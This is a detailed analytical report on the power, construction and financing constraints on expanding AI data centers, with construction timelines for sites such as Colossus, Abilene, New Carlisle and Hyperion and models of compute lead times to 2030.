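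Fuel cells produce electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. Factories make them in small identical units, so a developer can install them quickly and add more later. Bloom Energy, an American manufacturer, announced in July 2025 that it expected to power an entire Oracle data center within 90 days. Fuel cells may be the best option for a developer that needs power quickly, but factory output limits the supply. At the time, Bloom planned to have the capacity to make two gigawatts of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, which is a tenth of GE Vernova's turbine output and twice what one large AI site could use.

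Solar panels with batteries take about two years, including permits and construction, according to the estimate that Newkirk and colleagues use. The equipment is easier to get than turbines and needs no fuel deliveries. The main difficulties are land and weather. A site needs enough panels and batteries to get through its worst run of cloudy days, and building for those days makes solar power expensive.

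Newkirk and colleagues compare two places that receive about the same amount of sunlight over a year. Solar power with batteries costs 21 cents per kilowatt-hour in a dry part of Colorado but 61 cents in a foggy part of northern California, because the foggy area's worst five-day period is much darker.

The last option is to stay on the grid but let the operator cut the supply at peak times. This could be the fastest route to very large amounts of power, since it uses existing plants and lines. Grids are built to meet demand in a few extreme hours a year, so they have spare capacity most of the time. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found the US power system could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand, or 10% of the national peak, if the new users could cut their annual consumption by about 0.25%. For a data center running around the clock, that is equivalent to 22 hours a year without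 power.

A developer can cover those hours with batteries or generators, or pause a training run, but it is harder to pause a service that millions of customers are using. A particular substation may also lack spare capacity even if the country as a whole has plenty, so a flexible customer may still need a new transformer or line before it can connect. The 76-gigawatt figure is a limit on how much load the existing system could absorb, and does not measure how quickly anyone could connect that much.

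### What a year of waiting costs

These options differ in both speed and price, so a developer needs some way to decide how much extra to pay for faster power. Newkirk and colleagues do this with a *speed-adjusted* cost of energy. The ordinary measure divides the lifetime cost of a power system by the electricity it delivers. They add the value of the computing that the developer forgoes while it waits:

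**Speed-adjusted cost = (construction costs + operating costs + value of forgone computing) ÷ electricity delivered**

They discount future costs and future electricity by 7% a year. To value the forgone computing, they multiply idle GPU-hours by $2.40, the market price of renting an Nvidia H100 for an hour. They reason that a company that can't get at least that much value from its own chips should rent them out.

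The researchers apply this measure to four ways of powering a data center across the continental United States: a grid connection, an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup, and two versions of solar with batteries. One solar version uses alternating current (AC), as the grid does, and the other uses direct current (DC) throughout. Solar panels produce DC, batteries store it and chips run on it, so an AC system has to convert the power to AC and back. Removing those conversions saves equipment, wastes less electricity and lowers the cost by an average of 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour.

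One example is a data center with 100,000 GPUs in the Permian Basin of West Texas. It needs enough generating equipment for a peak load of about 131 megawatts, including cooling and a safety margin. Electricity costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour from the DC system and 33 cents from the AC system. The unrounded difference of 6.2 cents adds up to $570 million in present value over the life of the project.

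Both versions are far more expensive than grid power, which the researchers put at 5.5 cents in Houston. But the chips are worth much more than the electricity. At $2.40 per GPU-hour, a year's use of 100,000 GPUs is worth about $2.1 billion. For this project, 6.2 cents per kilowatt-hour is equivalent to $570 million, so a one-year delay costs about as much as adding 20 cents to the price of every kilowatt-hour it will use. The gap between solar power in the Permian Basin and grid power in Houston is also a little over 20 cents. So at Texas prices, the grid is the better choice only if the connection is ready no more than about a year after the solar plant would be.

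The model assumes that solar takes two years, gas about four, and a grid connection between two and a half and five, depending on the state. DC solar therefore has the lowest speed-adjusted cost in 85% of locations, even though it is rarely the cheapest before the adjustment. Grid power has the lowest adjusted cost in nearly all the others, where connections are relatively quick and either electricity is cheap or sunlight is weak. East Texas and Georgia have three-year connections and industrial power below 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Maine has weak sunlight and the fastest grid connections in the country.

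Gas does badly in this version because it takes longer than solar to get running and, where gas is cheapest, usually costs more than grid power. If a gas plant could be ready in three years, choosing it over solar would mean losing one year of computing instead of two. Gas would then be the cheapest choice in 35% of locations, mainly in the Midwest, the Appalachians and the Pacific Northwest. DC solar would still be cheapest in 55%, and the grid in 9%.

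The researchers conclude convincingly that a developer should pay a lot for earlier power when the chips are this valuable. Their 85% figure is less certain. It is a share of places, including many where nobody plans a data center, and it depends on solar being ready in two years everywhere. The researchers assume that developers can acquire land without delay, and they allow about four acres for each megawatt of solar panels. If panels produce a quarter of their rated output on average, a gigawatt data center would need roughly 25 square miles of land for them, and assembling that much could easily take an extra year. In much of the country, a one-year delay would eliminate most of solar's advantage over the grid.

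The $2.40 price may also overstate the cost of waiting. It treats every hour without power as a loss of the chip's full rental value, as if the developer had already bought the chips and left them in storage. A developer that knows its power will be late can order the chips later, keep its money until then, and perhaps get better chips. It then loses only the profit from the chips, which is less than their rental value. But a developer racing a rival might value an early chip at much more than the rental price. At the median location, solar and the grid break even at $1.61 an hour, so the result would hold at a moderately lower price but not at a much lower one.

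The grid waiting times that Newkirk and colleagues use may be too short, and longer ones would favor solar. They had to estimate the times from the queues for power plants, and no state in their model has a wait longer than five years. Song and colleagues give seven years for data centers in Virginia. They also give five years for Atlanta, while Newkirk and colleagues use three for Georgia. With two more years of waiting, the grid would probably no longer be the better option in Georgia.

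Some of the equipment for an all-DC system is not yet commercially available, and nobody has shown that such a system works at more than 100 megawatts. A conventional AC system avoids these problems, and by the estimate above, its extra 9 cents is equivalent to about five months of waiting. Solar with AC equipment could therefore often still be the better choice where the grid or a gas plant would take a year or two longer than solar.

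### Whether electricity is scarce or only hard to deliver

The heads of large AI companies often describe electricity as the limit on their growth. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that every future data center will be "power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build larger clusters if it could get the energy. One of TSMC's cloud customers said its limit was chips, but it had arranged its power years in advance.

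Gillett, who quotes Huang and Zuckerberg, argues that the United States has enough electricity and that the problem is connecting new data centers and power plants to the grid. The evidence for spare capacity supports him for the next few years. If flexible users could add 76 gigawatts of demand to the existing system, a national shortage of power plants can't explain the delay at a one-gigawatt site in Virginia. The delay comes from connection studies, local lines and substations, and rules that assume every customer will need full power when the grid is most strained.

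Spare capacity will eventually run out, though. Osmonbekov cites a forecast from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which oversees grid reliability, that summer peak demand will rise by more than 224 gigawatts over ten years, about three times the capacity that flexible connections could provide. Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies told Osmonbekov that data centers account for about half of the growth, and that the other causes include electric vehicles, heating and manufacturing. The country will therefore need many new power plants, but turbine makers have already sold most of what they can produce through 2030. Delivering power seems to be the main constraint now, but generating it could become one by the end of the decade.

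In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the IEA projects that under governments' stated policies, the world's data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice the 485 they used in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the agency expects delayed grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to limit growth. Planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support, and the agency doesn't expect developers to build all of them.

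On this projection, continuous power demand from the world's data centers grows by an average of about 12 gigawatts a year. A developer with two gigawatts of data centers that wanted to expand tenfold with similar chips would need another 18 gigawatts of capacity. If the new sites ran at 80% of their maximum, they would draw about 14 gigawatts on average, which is more than a year's growth in demand from all data centers worldwide.

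## Data center construction: observed times from ground-breaking to full load

Builders have finished some of the world's largest AI data centers faster than most American utilities could have connected them to the grid. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now SpaceXAI), had 100,000 chips running in Memphis a little over four months after work began. Most sites take much longer, and a gigawatt campus usually takes two years or more from the start of land clearing.

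Companies rarely publish full construction schedules, so many of the best public dates come from Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

### How Epoch AI dates a site

A large data center is hard to hide from satellites. The Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images about every three days, unless clouds block the view, and these are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Epoch AI also buys high-resolution images in which its analysts can count the fans on the cooling equipment. The number and size of the fans indicate how much heat the site can remove, and therefore how much electricity its computers can use, which is called the site's *IT power*. The whole facility usually draws 1.2 to 1.4 times as much, because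 cooling and lighting need electricity too.

Permits fill some of the gaps. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally needs an air quality permit, which shows how many generators it plans to install and how large they are. These figures give a rough idea of the site's eventual size before there is much to photograph.

Epoch AI records when construction visibly starts, when the site first operates, and when its total power reaches one gigawatt. The date of first operation is the hardest to determine, because satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are running. By default, Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is complete for workers to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, it delays the estimated date until there is evidence of both.

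This allowance looks too short for several of the largest sites. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, runs chips for the AI developer Anthropic. One building there had a complete roof in May 2025, but Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* doesn't count it as operating until December. Cleanview, an energy data company, dates the first finished shell at OpenAI's Abilene site to December 2024, nine months before the first building was in full use.

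Company statements aren't enough to establish construction times, because companies use different start and end points. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) counts construction at New Carlisle from September 2024 and reports seven buildings running within seven months. Epoch AI counts from the first land clearing, in February 2024, and reports seven buildings running after 16 months.

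Epoch AI also makes mistakes that it later corrects. In mid-April 2026, *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four of Abilene's eight buildings as operational. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips there, said 200 megawatts were running, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI now says the other two of those four became operational in May.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It allows for an error of about three months in operating dates at record-setting sites and six months elsewhere.

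### From cleared land to one gigawatt

Epoch AI keeps a dated history of each site, including *Colossus 2* (xAI's second large site in Memphis), *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Meta Hyperion*. The construction times below come from these histories and are counted in months from the start of work. The gigawatt column shows total facility power, which is Epoch AI's estimate of IT power plus an allowance for cooling and other equipment.

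| Site | Work began | First operation | One gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI Colossus 1, Tennessee | April 2024 | August 2024 (4) | Not planned |
| xAI Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 (8) | June 2026 (16) |
| Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 (16) | March 2026 (25) |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 (16) | November 2026 (29) |
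| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | December 2024 | January 2028, projected (36) | January 2028, projected (36) |

The middle of this range agrees with Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, which gives a median of two to two and a half years from land clearing to one gigawatt. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from construction to operation across all the sites in the database at the start of 2026.

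A developer can start using a campus before all of it is finished. Abilene's eight buildings, each with roughly 100 megawatts of IT power, came into use over about 13 months. OpenAI had the first in September 2025 and the second in December. Two more followed in May 2026 and another two by September. Oracle gave no date for the last two, but Epoch AI estimates, by extrapolating from the pace of the earlier buildings, that they were ready around the start of November.

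Even this schedule was fast. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that thousands of people worked around the clock on the first two buildings, and that Crusoe, the company building the campus, declared them operational a year after their frames began to go up.

All these times understate the lead time for a sudden expansion, which runs from the firm decision to expand. The times based on satellite images start when machines begin to clear the land. By then the developer has found a site, arranged at least some power and obtained its first permits. At Abilene, the substation that could power the first two buildings dated from 2022, two years before anyone cleared land for them. Epoch AI also includes a planned data center only if construction has begun and the project has a good chance of completion, so projects that are abandoned early don't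 lengthen the average.

### Colossus 1 in 122 days

xAI says it built Colossus 1 in 122 days. A presentation by the investment firm BOND counts those days back from August 30, 2024, when the cluster ran its first job. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives almost the same picture. Work began on April 24 with a new road on the site, about 25,000 chips were running by August 11, and 100,000 were running by September 2, which was 131 days after the start.

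xAI saved the most time by using an existing building. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* describes how it took over a closed Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis and filled it with GPUs. It also used mobile gas turbines to start the site instead of waiting for a full grid connection. A second substation was still not quite connected in March 2025, six months after the first 100,000 chips were running. Satellite images first showed a third substation connected to the building in February 2026.

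xAI later replaced much of the original cooling equipment too. Epoch AI estimates that this work reduced the site's usable capacity by about a quarter for several weeks in the autumn of 2025. That is a modest price for having the chips a year earlier, but the speed did depend on leaving some of the work until later.

The first phase was also small by today's standards, with 139 megawatts of IT power, about a seventh of what Colossus 2 had in June 2026. The timing of the next 100,000 chips is less certain. xAI says it doubled the site in another 92 days, which would mean about the end of November 2024, but Epoch AI lists all 200,000 chips as online only in February 2025. xAI may have been counting installed chips while Epoch AI was looking for signs of use.

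### Whether Colossus 2 repeated it

At Colossus 2, xAI again started with an existing building and generated its own power. It put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there, and added a large battery installation. The first cluster, with about 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors, was running by October 19, 2025, nearly eight months after land clearing began.

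The first phase of Colossus 2 took almost twice as long as that of Colossus 1, but it was also larger, with 239 megawatts of IT power. In both cases xAI added about one megawatt a day. The pace then tripled, as Colossus 2 grew from 239 to 946 megawatts over the next eight months. Its computing capacity doubled in the ten weeks before mid-June 2026, from 556,000 to 1.11 million H100-equivalents.

xAI therefore repeated the feat in the sense that matters most. It reached a gigawatt in just under 16 months, while Amazon took 25 and OpenAI's partners took 29. Latitude Media's *How xAI set the tone for speed to power in 2025* quotes Cleanview's founder, Michael Thomas, as saying that xAI was bringing power and chips online faster than anyone else.

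Colossus 2 took longer to build than xAI had announced. When Musk said the site had reached a gigawatt, Epoch AI could find only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI had also been too optimistic. It had projected that Colossus 2 would take 12 months, Quartz (2026) reports.

Other developers could copy much of this. They would need a large empty industrial building near a gas pipeline, turbines that they could rent or had already ordered, and a local government willing to approve the turbines quickly. There can't be many such places, so the method is harder to use for ten sites than for one. It also doesn't speed up the supply of chips. xAI could fill a factory with 100,000 GPUs in one summer only because it had secured them in advance.

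Outside observers can underestimate how soon a half-empty site will fill up. Colossus 2 doubled its computing power in ten weeks between April and June, but xAI had started work more than a year earlier, and by January satellite images already showed it installing cooling for the expansion.

### Why computing capacity grows faster than power

Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest single data center had doubled about every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The estimate uses only ten observations, and when Epoch AI varied them at random to allow for measurement error, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the highest electric power of any single data center has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, from 237 megawatts in August 2024 to 946 in June 2026.

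Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, which explains the difference. A site's computing capacity is its power multiplied by the computing it gets from each megawatt:

**Growth in computing = growth in power × growth in computing per megawatt**

Power that doubles every ten months grows 2.3-fold a year. For total computing to grow 3.3-fold a year, computing per megawatt has to grow about 1.4-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found a similar rate over a longer period. Computing per watt in leading systems improved 1.34-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, almost entirely because of more efficient chips.

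The two Memphis sites show the same improvement. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power in September 2024, and Colossus 2 had about 1,180 in June 2026, a 1.3-fold increase per year.

The data center with the most power may not have the most computing capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first for IT power, with 1,037 megawatts, but ranked Colossus 2 first for computing capacity. New Carlisle had only 818,000 H100-equivalents because its Amazon Trainium2 chips do less computing per megawatt than the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2.

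A developer that can't get more electricity can still increase its computing capacity by replacing old chips with newer ones. At the rates above, though, doubling capacity this way would take two years or more and require buying a complete new set of chips.

### The June 2026 pipeline, checked in November

Large sites take so long to build that the size of the largest one is partly predictable. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the largest site would have 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026 (Colossus 2), 2.0 million in October 2027 (Google DeepMind's Goodnight site), 3.5 million in November 2027 (the data center company QTS's site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa) and 3.7 million in January 2028 (Meta's Hyperion). On these figures, the largest site would grow a little over threefold in 18 months.

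Some of the forecasts have since come due, and Epoch AI has revised others. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records the change at Cedar Rapids, and Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes the delays at Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio. Capacity in this comparison is in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Latest estimate by late November |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 0.82 in June 2026 | 0.82 in October 2026 |
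| Colossus 2 | 1.1 in July 2026 | 1.1 in June 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus | 1.0 in October 2026 | 0.54 in August 2026, 1.0 in July 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene | 1.0 in November 2026 | 1.0 in November 2026 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 0.99 in November 2026, 3.5 a year later | First phase not in the top five, 2.3 when complete |
| Meta Hyperion | 3.7 in January 2028 | 4.1 in January 2028 |

Colossus 2 and Abilene were on time, New Carlisle was four months late, and Prometheus is running about nine months late. Cedar Rapids wasn't among the five largest sites in late November, so it had at most 637,000 H100-equivalents, the capacity of the fifth-largest site. In June, Epoch AI expected Cedar Rapids and the other four sites named here to have a combined capacity of about 4.9 million H100-equivalents by mid-November. They had between 3.5 million and 4.1 million, or 71% to 84% of the forecast.

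Part of that shortfall was a counting error. In June, Epoch AI thought Prometheus already had 760,000 H100-equivalents and held the world record. It now estimates that the site had 419,000 at the time.

The forecast for the record size has so far been more accurate than the forecasts for individual sites. Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, and through late November none was larger. It now projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1.8 million in February 2027, so the record may approach two million several months earlier than the June figures implied.

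The January 2028 figure has changed little, but it is less certain than that suggests. To reach 4.1 million H100-equivalents on 1,632 megawatts, Hyperion would need chips that do more than twice as much computing per megawatt as those at Colossus 2. With chips like those at Colossus 2, the same buildings and power would yield only about 1.9 million. Epoch AI cut its Cedar Rapids forecast by more than a third in October for a similar reason, after deciding that older Nvidia chips would fill part of a site it had expected to run entirely on the new Rubin generation.

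### Finished buildings that wait for power

Meta built much of Prometheus out of weatherproof tents, which go up quickly. It began clearing land for one group of them in June 2025, and at least one had a complete roof by mid-October. With the default allowance of 150 days from finished roof to operation, that tent would have been running in March 2026. But the group depends on a gas plant called Socrates North, and drone video from August 2026 showed none of the plant's turbines operating. Epoch AI expected the plant to be ready at the end of November. Six other tents looked finished in August but may have to wait until mid-2028 for a different power plant.

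At Hyperion, by contrast, power is expected to be ready before the data center. Epoch AI expected new power stations for a 1.8-gigawatt load to be in service by December 2026, but it doesn't expect the data center to operate until January 2028, the date Meta has given for the first phase. That may be too cautious, and part of the site could well start earlier. Two buildings had finished roofs by April 2026, with much of the cooling equipment in place. Meta has also announced that it will expand the campus to five gigawatts, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Epoch AI had found no concrete evidence by September that the site alone would reach that size.

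### Stargate, local opposition and labor

Stargate, the $500 billion program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, has seven sites in the United States with more than nine gigawatts of planned capacity. Only the Abilene site was operating in April 2026. Work on the other six began between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI projects that five of them will be complete at the end of 2028, about three years after they started.

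One of the five is in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI announced that this site and another in Lordstown, Ohio, could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. The current projection is that Milam will reach 1.2 gigawatts at the end of 2028 and Lordstown will reach no more than 0.3 gigawatts, with no completion date, so the two sites are likely to be at least a year late.

OpenAI has also abandoned a plan to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, and says it will put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the expansion site and kept the same builder. When one developer cancels, another can therefore build sooner, because it gets land and construction plans that would have taken months to prepare.

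Local opposition is another cause of delay. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and residents have opposed the Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan. A ban like Lordstown's doesn't necessarily stop a project already under way, but it reduces the number of places where a developer can build next. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment now threaten even projects backed by the largest technology companies.

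The labor shortage is a particular problem for a developer that wants to expand suddenly. Hyperion alone is expected to support 7,500 construction jobs. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that the large cloud companies are competing for the same inputs, above all skilled labor. A rich developer can hire electricians away from a rival's site, which delays the rival, but it can't train thousands of new ones in a few months.

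In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of all proposed data centers above 100 megawatts, and half of those built to reach their planned power. It concludes that only 25% of the planned power will be in active use. That figure seems too low even on these assumptions, since a site that falls short of its planned power still uses some. Martucci reports a Goldman Sachs forecast that implies 40% to 50% of planned capacity won't arrive as planned.

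These forecasts cover many speculative proposals, so they are a poor guide to sites where a leading developer has already begun work. The record for those sites is better but still uneven. According to Quartz, Epoch AI expected five data centers to reach a gigawatt during 2026. By late November, Epoch AI estimated that only three were above that level: New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene. The next largest, Microsoft's site in Atlanta, had 636 megawatts of IT power, or at most about 890 megawatts in total.

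## How the separate delays combine, and what could shorten them

A data center can't run until it has chips, power and a finished building. A developer can work on all three at once, and the slowest of them then determines when the site opens. But some steps can't start until another is finished, and those delays add up. A large project usually has both kinds:

**Lead time = longest of (chips, power, building) + installation**

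Suppose a developer orders chips that take 12 months, starts a building that takes 24 and requests a grid connection that takes 48, all on the same day. Installation takes another three months, so the site opens in month 51. Paying extra for faster chips or a faster building would not open the site sooner, because both would already be ready before the grid connection. If the developer instead installs its own generators in 24 months, the site opens in month 27. Speeding up power alone would then bring no further gain, because the building also takes 24 months.

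*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes how an off-grid AI data center could start running in about 24 months if engineers plan around the slowest parts of the project and choose equipment carefully. The design uses open-air circuit breakers, for example, because metal-enclosed switchgear takes longer to arrive. A site that needs a new transmission line would wait much longer, since these lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers* (2026).

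Chip supply has more steps that must happen in order. If existing plants are full, TSMC first has to refit one, which takes about two years. Making the chips and putting them into servers takes about six more months, and the developer then needs a few months to install them. The total is almost three years, and starting the data center building early does not shorten it.

Even when work runs in parallel, one late item holds up the whole site. If chips, power, the building and skilled workers each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all four are ready on time is 41%.

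### Four sources of computing power

A simple accounting rule shows what these delays mean for a developer's whole computing stock, *t* months after it decides to expand:

**H(t) = H₀ + D(t) + R(t) + N(t)**

- H₀ is the stock on the day of the decision.
- D(t) is what has arrived from earlier orders, the developer's pipeline.
- R(t) is hardware that the developer has taken over from others, for example by renting or buying it.
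- N(t) is what has arrived from orders that the developer placed after its decision.

A shipment that Nvidia diverts from another customer counts toward R(t), because it doesn't change the world's chip supply. (This R is unrelated to the feedback strength in Burtsev's formula.) The rule ignores chips that break or are retired.

N(t) stays at zero until the shortest lead time has passed. Until then, the developer's stock depends only on what it already has, what it ordered earlier and what it can get from others.

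### A tenfold order, month by month

Consider a developer that decides today to increase its computing stock tenfold. The example rests on these assumptions:

- Today's stock is 1, and the target is 10.
- Earlier orders add 1 a year for two years, at an even pace, and then run out.
- The developer takes over no hardware from anyone else.
- The first newly ordered chips start work in month 12, after three months of waiting for a production slot, six months of production and three months of installation. Existing sites have room and power for only 0.2 of them.
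- New sites with their own power open in month 24 and add 2.3.
- New sites on the grid open in month 48 and add the last 4.5.

| Month | Present stock, H₀ | Earlier orders, D | Taken over, R | New orders, N | Total, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 24 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 48 | 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |

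The new orders don't affect the developer's stock for the first 11 months. In month 12 they account for 9% of it. By month 24 the stock is 5.5, compared with 3 without the new orders.

A leading developer's pipeline could be much fuller than this. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a developer's computing power grows 12% a month and doubles every six months. But that growth comes from orders the developer has already placed, so a breakthrough today wouldn't speed it up.

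The example may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that suppliers can fill the whole order. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Ten times that would have been 17.4 million, more than the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide, according to the main estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

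### Epoch AI's lead-time model

The tenfold order was a single decision, but developers expand repeatedly. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that longer lead times would soon slow this growth. Its model is based on the fact that larger expansions run into constraints that take longer to overcome. The dollar figures here are the developer's total investment in computing, not the price of the building or plant.

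| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 |
| Significantly upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4 to 5 |

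At $300 billion, a developer might need tens or hundreds of millions of GPUs. TSMC made only one to two million H100s in 2024, so meeting that demand would require new plants. Between the first row and the last, investment grows tenfold four times, and the lead time grows by four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is therefore that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time, though it says the effect could be half as large.

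Long lead times don't slow growth by themselves. A shipyard that takes three years to build a ship can still launch one every month if it starts one every month and has enough docks. In the same way, a developer can begin its next data center long before it finishes the current one.

Epoch AI's forecast therefore also depends on a second cause of delay, investors waiting for returns. Nobody knows how profitable a much larger computing stock would be, and a thousandfold expansion would cost at least a thousand times as much. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI expects investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see how much money the resulting AI makes, and only then pay for the next. Each round has to wait for the one before it, so the delays add up.

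In 2025 OpenAI probably had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment, and the value of that equipment was growing about 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Epoch AI predicts that the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

### Growth since the forecast

OpenAI has disclosed the electric capacity of the data centers it uses, and Epoch AI has converted these figures into H100-equivalents:

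| End of year | Power (GW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 |

Growth in OpenAI's computing power sped up from 3.7-fold in 2024 to 4.5-fold in 2025. Spending has also grown faster than the 2.2-fold rate in the forecast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that spending on computing was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

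The size of the largest data center has also grown fast, about 3.3-fold a year, but that can't settle the question because a developer can expand by adding sites instead of building larger ones. Epoch AI found that in late 2025, only about 15% of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide was in 13 large American data centers. Even New Carlisle, the largest data center at the end of that year, had only about 40% of the capacity that Anthropic was using.

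The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared so far. It could still come, because the forecast runs to 2035 and many of the sites that opened in 2026 resulted from decisions made in 2024 or early 2025. OpenAI expects to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power will have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2025, somewhat more slowly than the earlier rate of threefold a year.

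OpenAI has also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world total, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, keeping up fourfold growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

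Supply may therefore be a better basis for a forecast than investors' caution. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, used bottlenecks in the chip supply chain to project that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year from March 2025, to 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027. That implies about 18 million at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million sold.

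### Whether investors waited

Anthropic's expansion is a test of the claim that investors wait for returns. The company announced a $50 billion plan for American data centers in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, and lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped. About $35 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and the other $15 billion for five data centers, which different companies are building at the same time.

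These lenders didn't wait to see whether the previous expansion had paid off, but they wanted protection. Broadcom, Google's design partner, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that debt but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support. They also release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Each stage depends on evidence that more equipment has been delivered, which the lenders could sell after a default, rather than on evidence of profit. This kind of staged investment doesn't add a delay between one expansion and the next.

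Money could still become the limit. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on computing had reduced demand for its shares, a sign that investors turn away from developers that seem to be moving too fast. An article in The Information about a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda calls capital the main bottleneck. Those companies have to borrow heavily, so they probably reach the limit sooner than Google or Microsoft would. But the largest companies are also stretching their finances. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

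### The Safety Report's judgment on growth to 2030

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) is more optimistic about supply than Epoch AI was in 2025. It concludes that, as long as investment continues, electricity and chip supplies are unlikely to slow the current growth in the computing power used for the largest training runs before 2030.

The largest training runs of 2030 are expected to need 4 to 16 gigawatts of electricity. American power projects, together with links between data centers in different regions, will probably be enough for runs of about 10 gigawatts, so a developer at the upper end of the range could still run short.

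On chips, they accept that a new plant takes three to five years but expect leading companies to keep growing by buying a large share of the world's supply. They cite an estimate that a single company owns 10 to 40% of the world's data center AI chips at any time. They also report that chip production could support a 2030 training run with 100,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's, while the current trend needs only 10,000 times as much.

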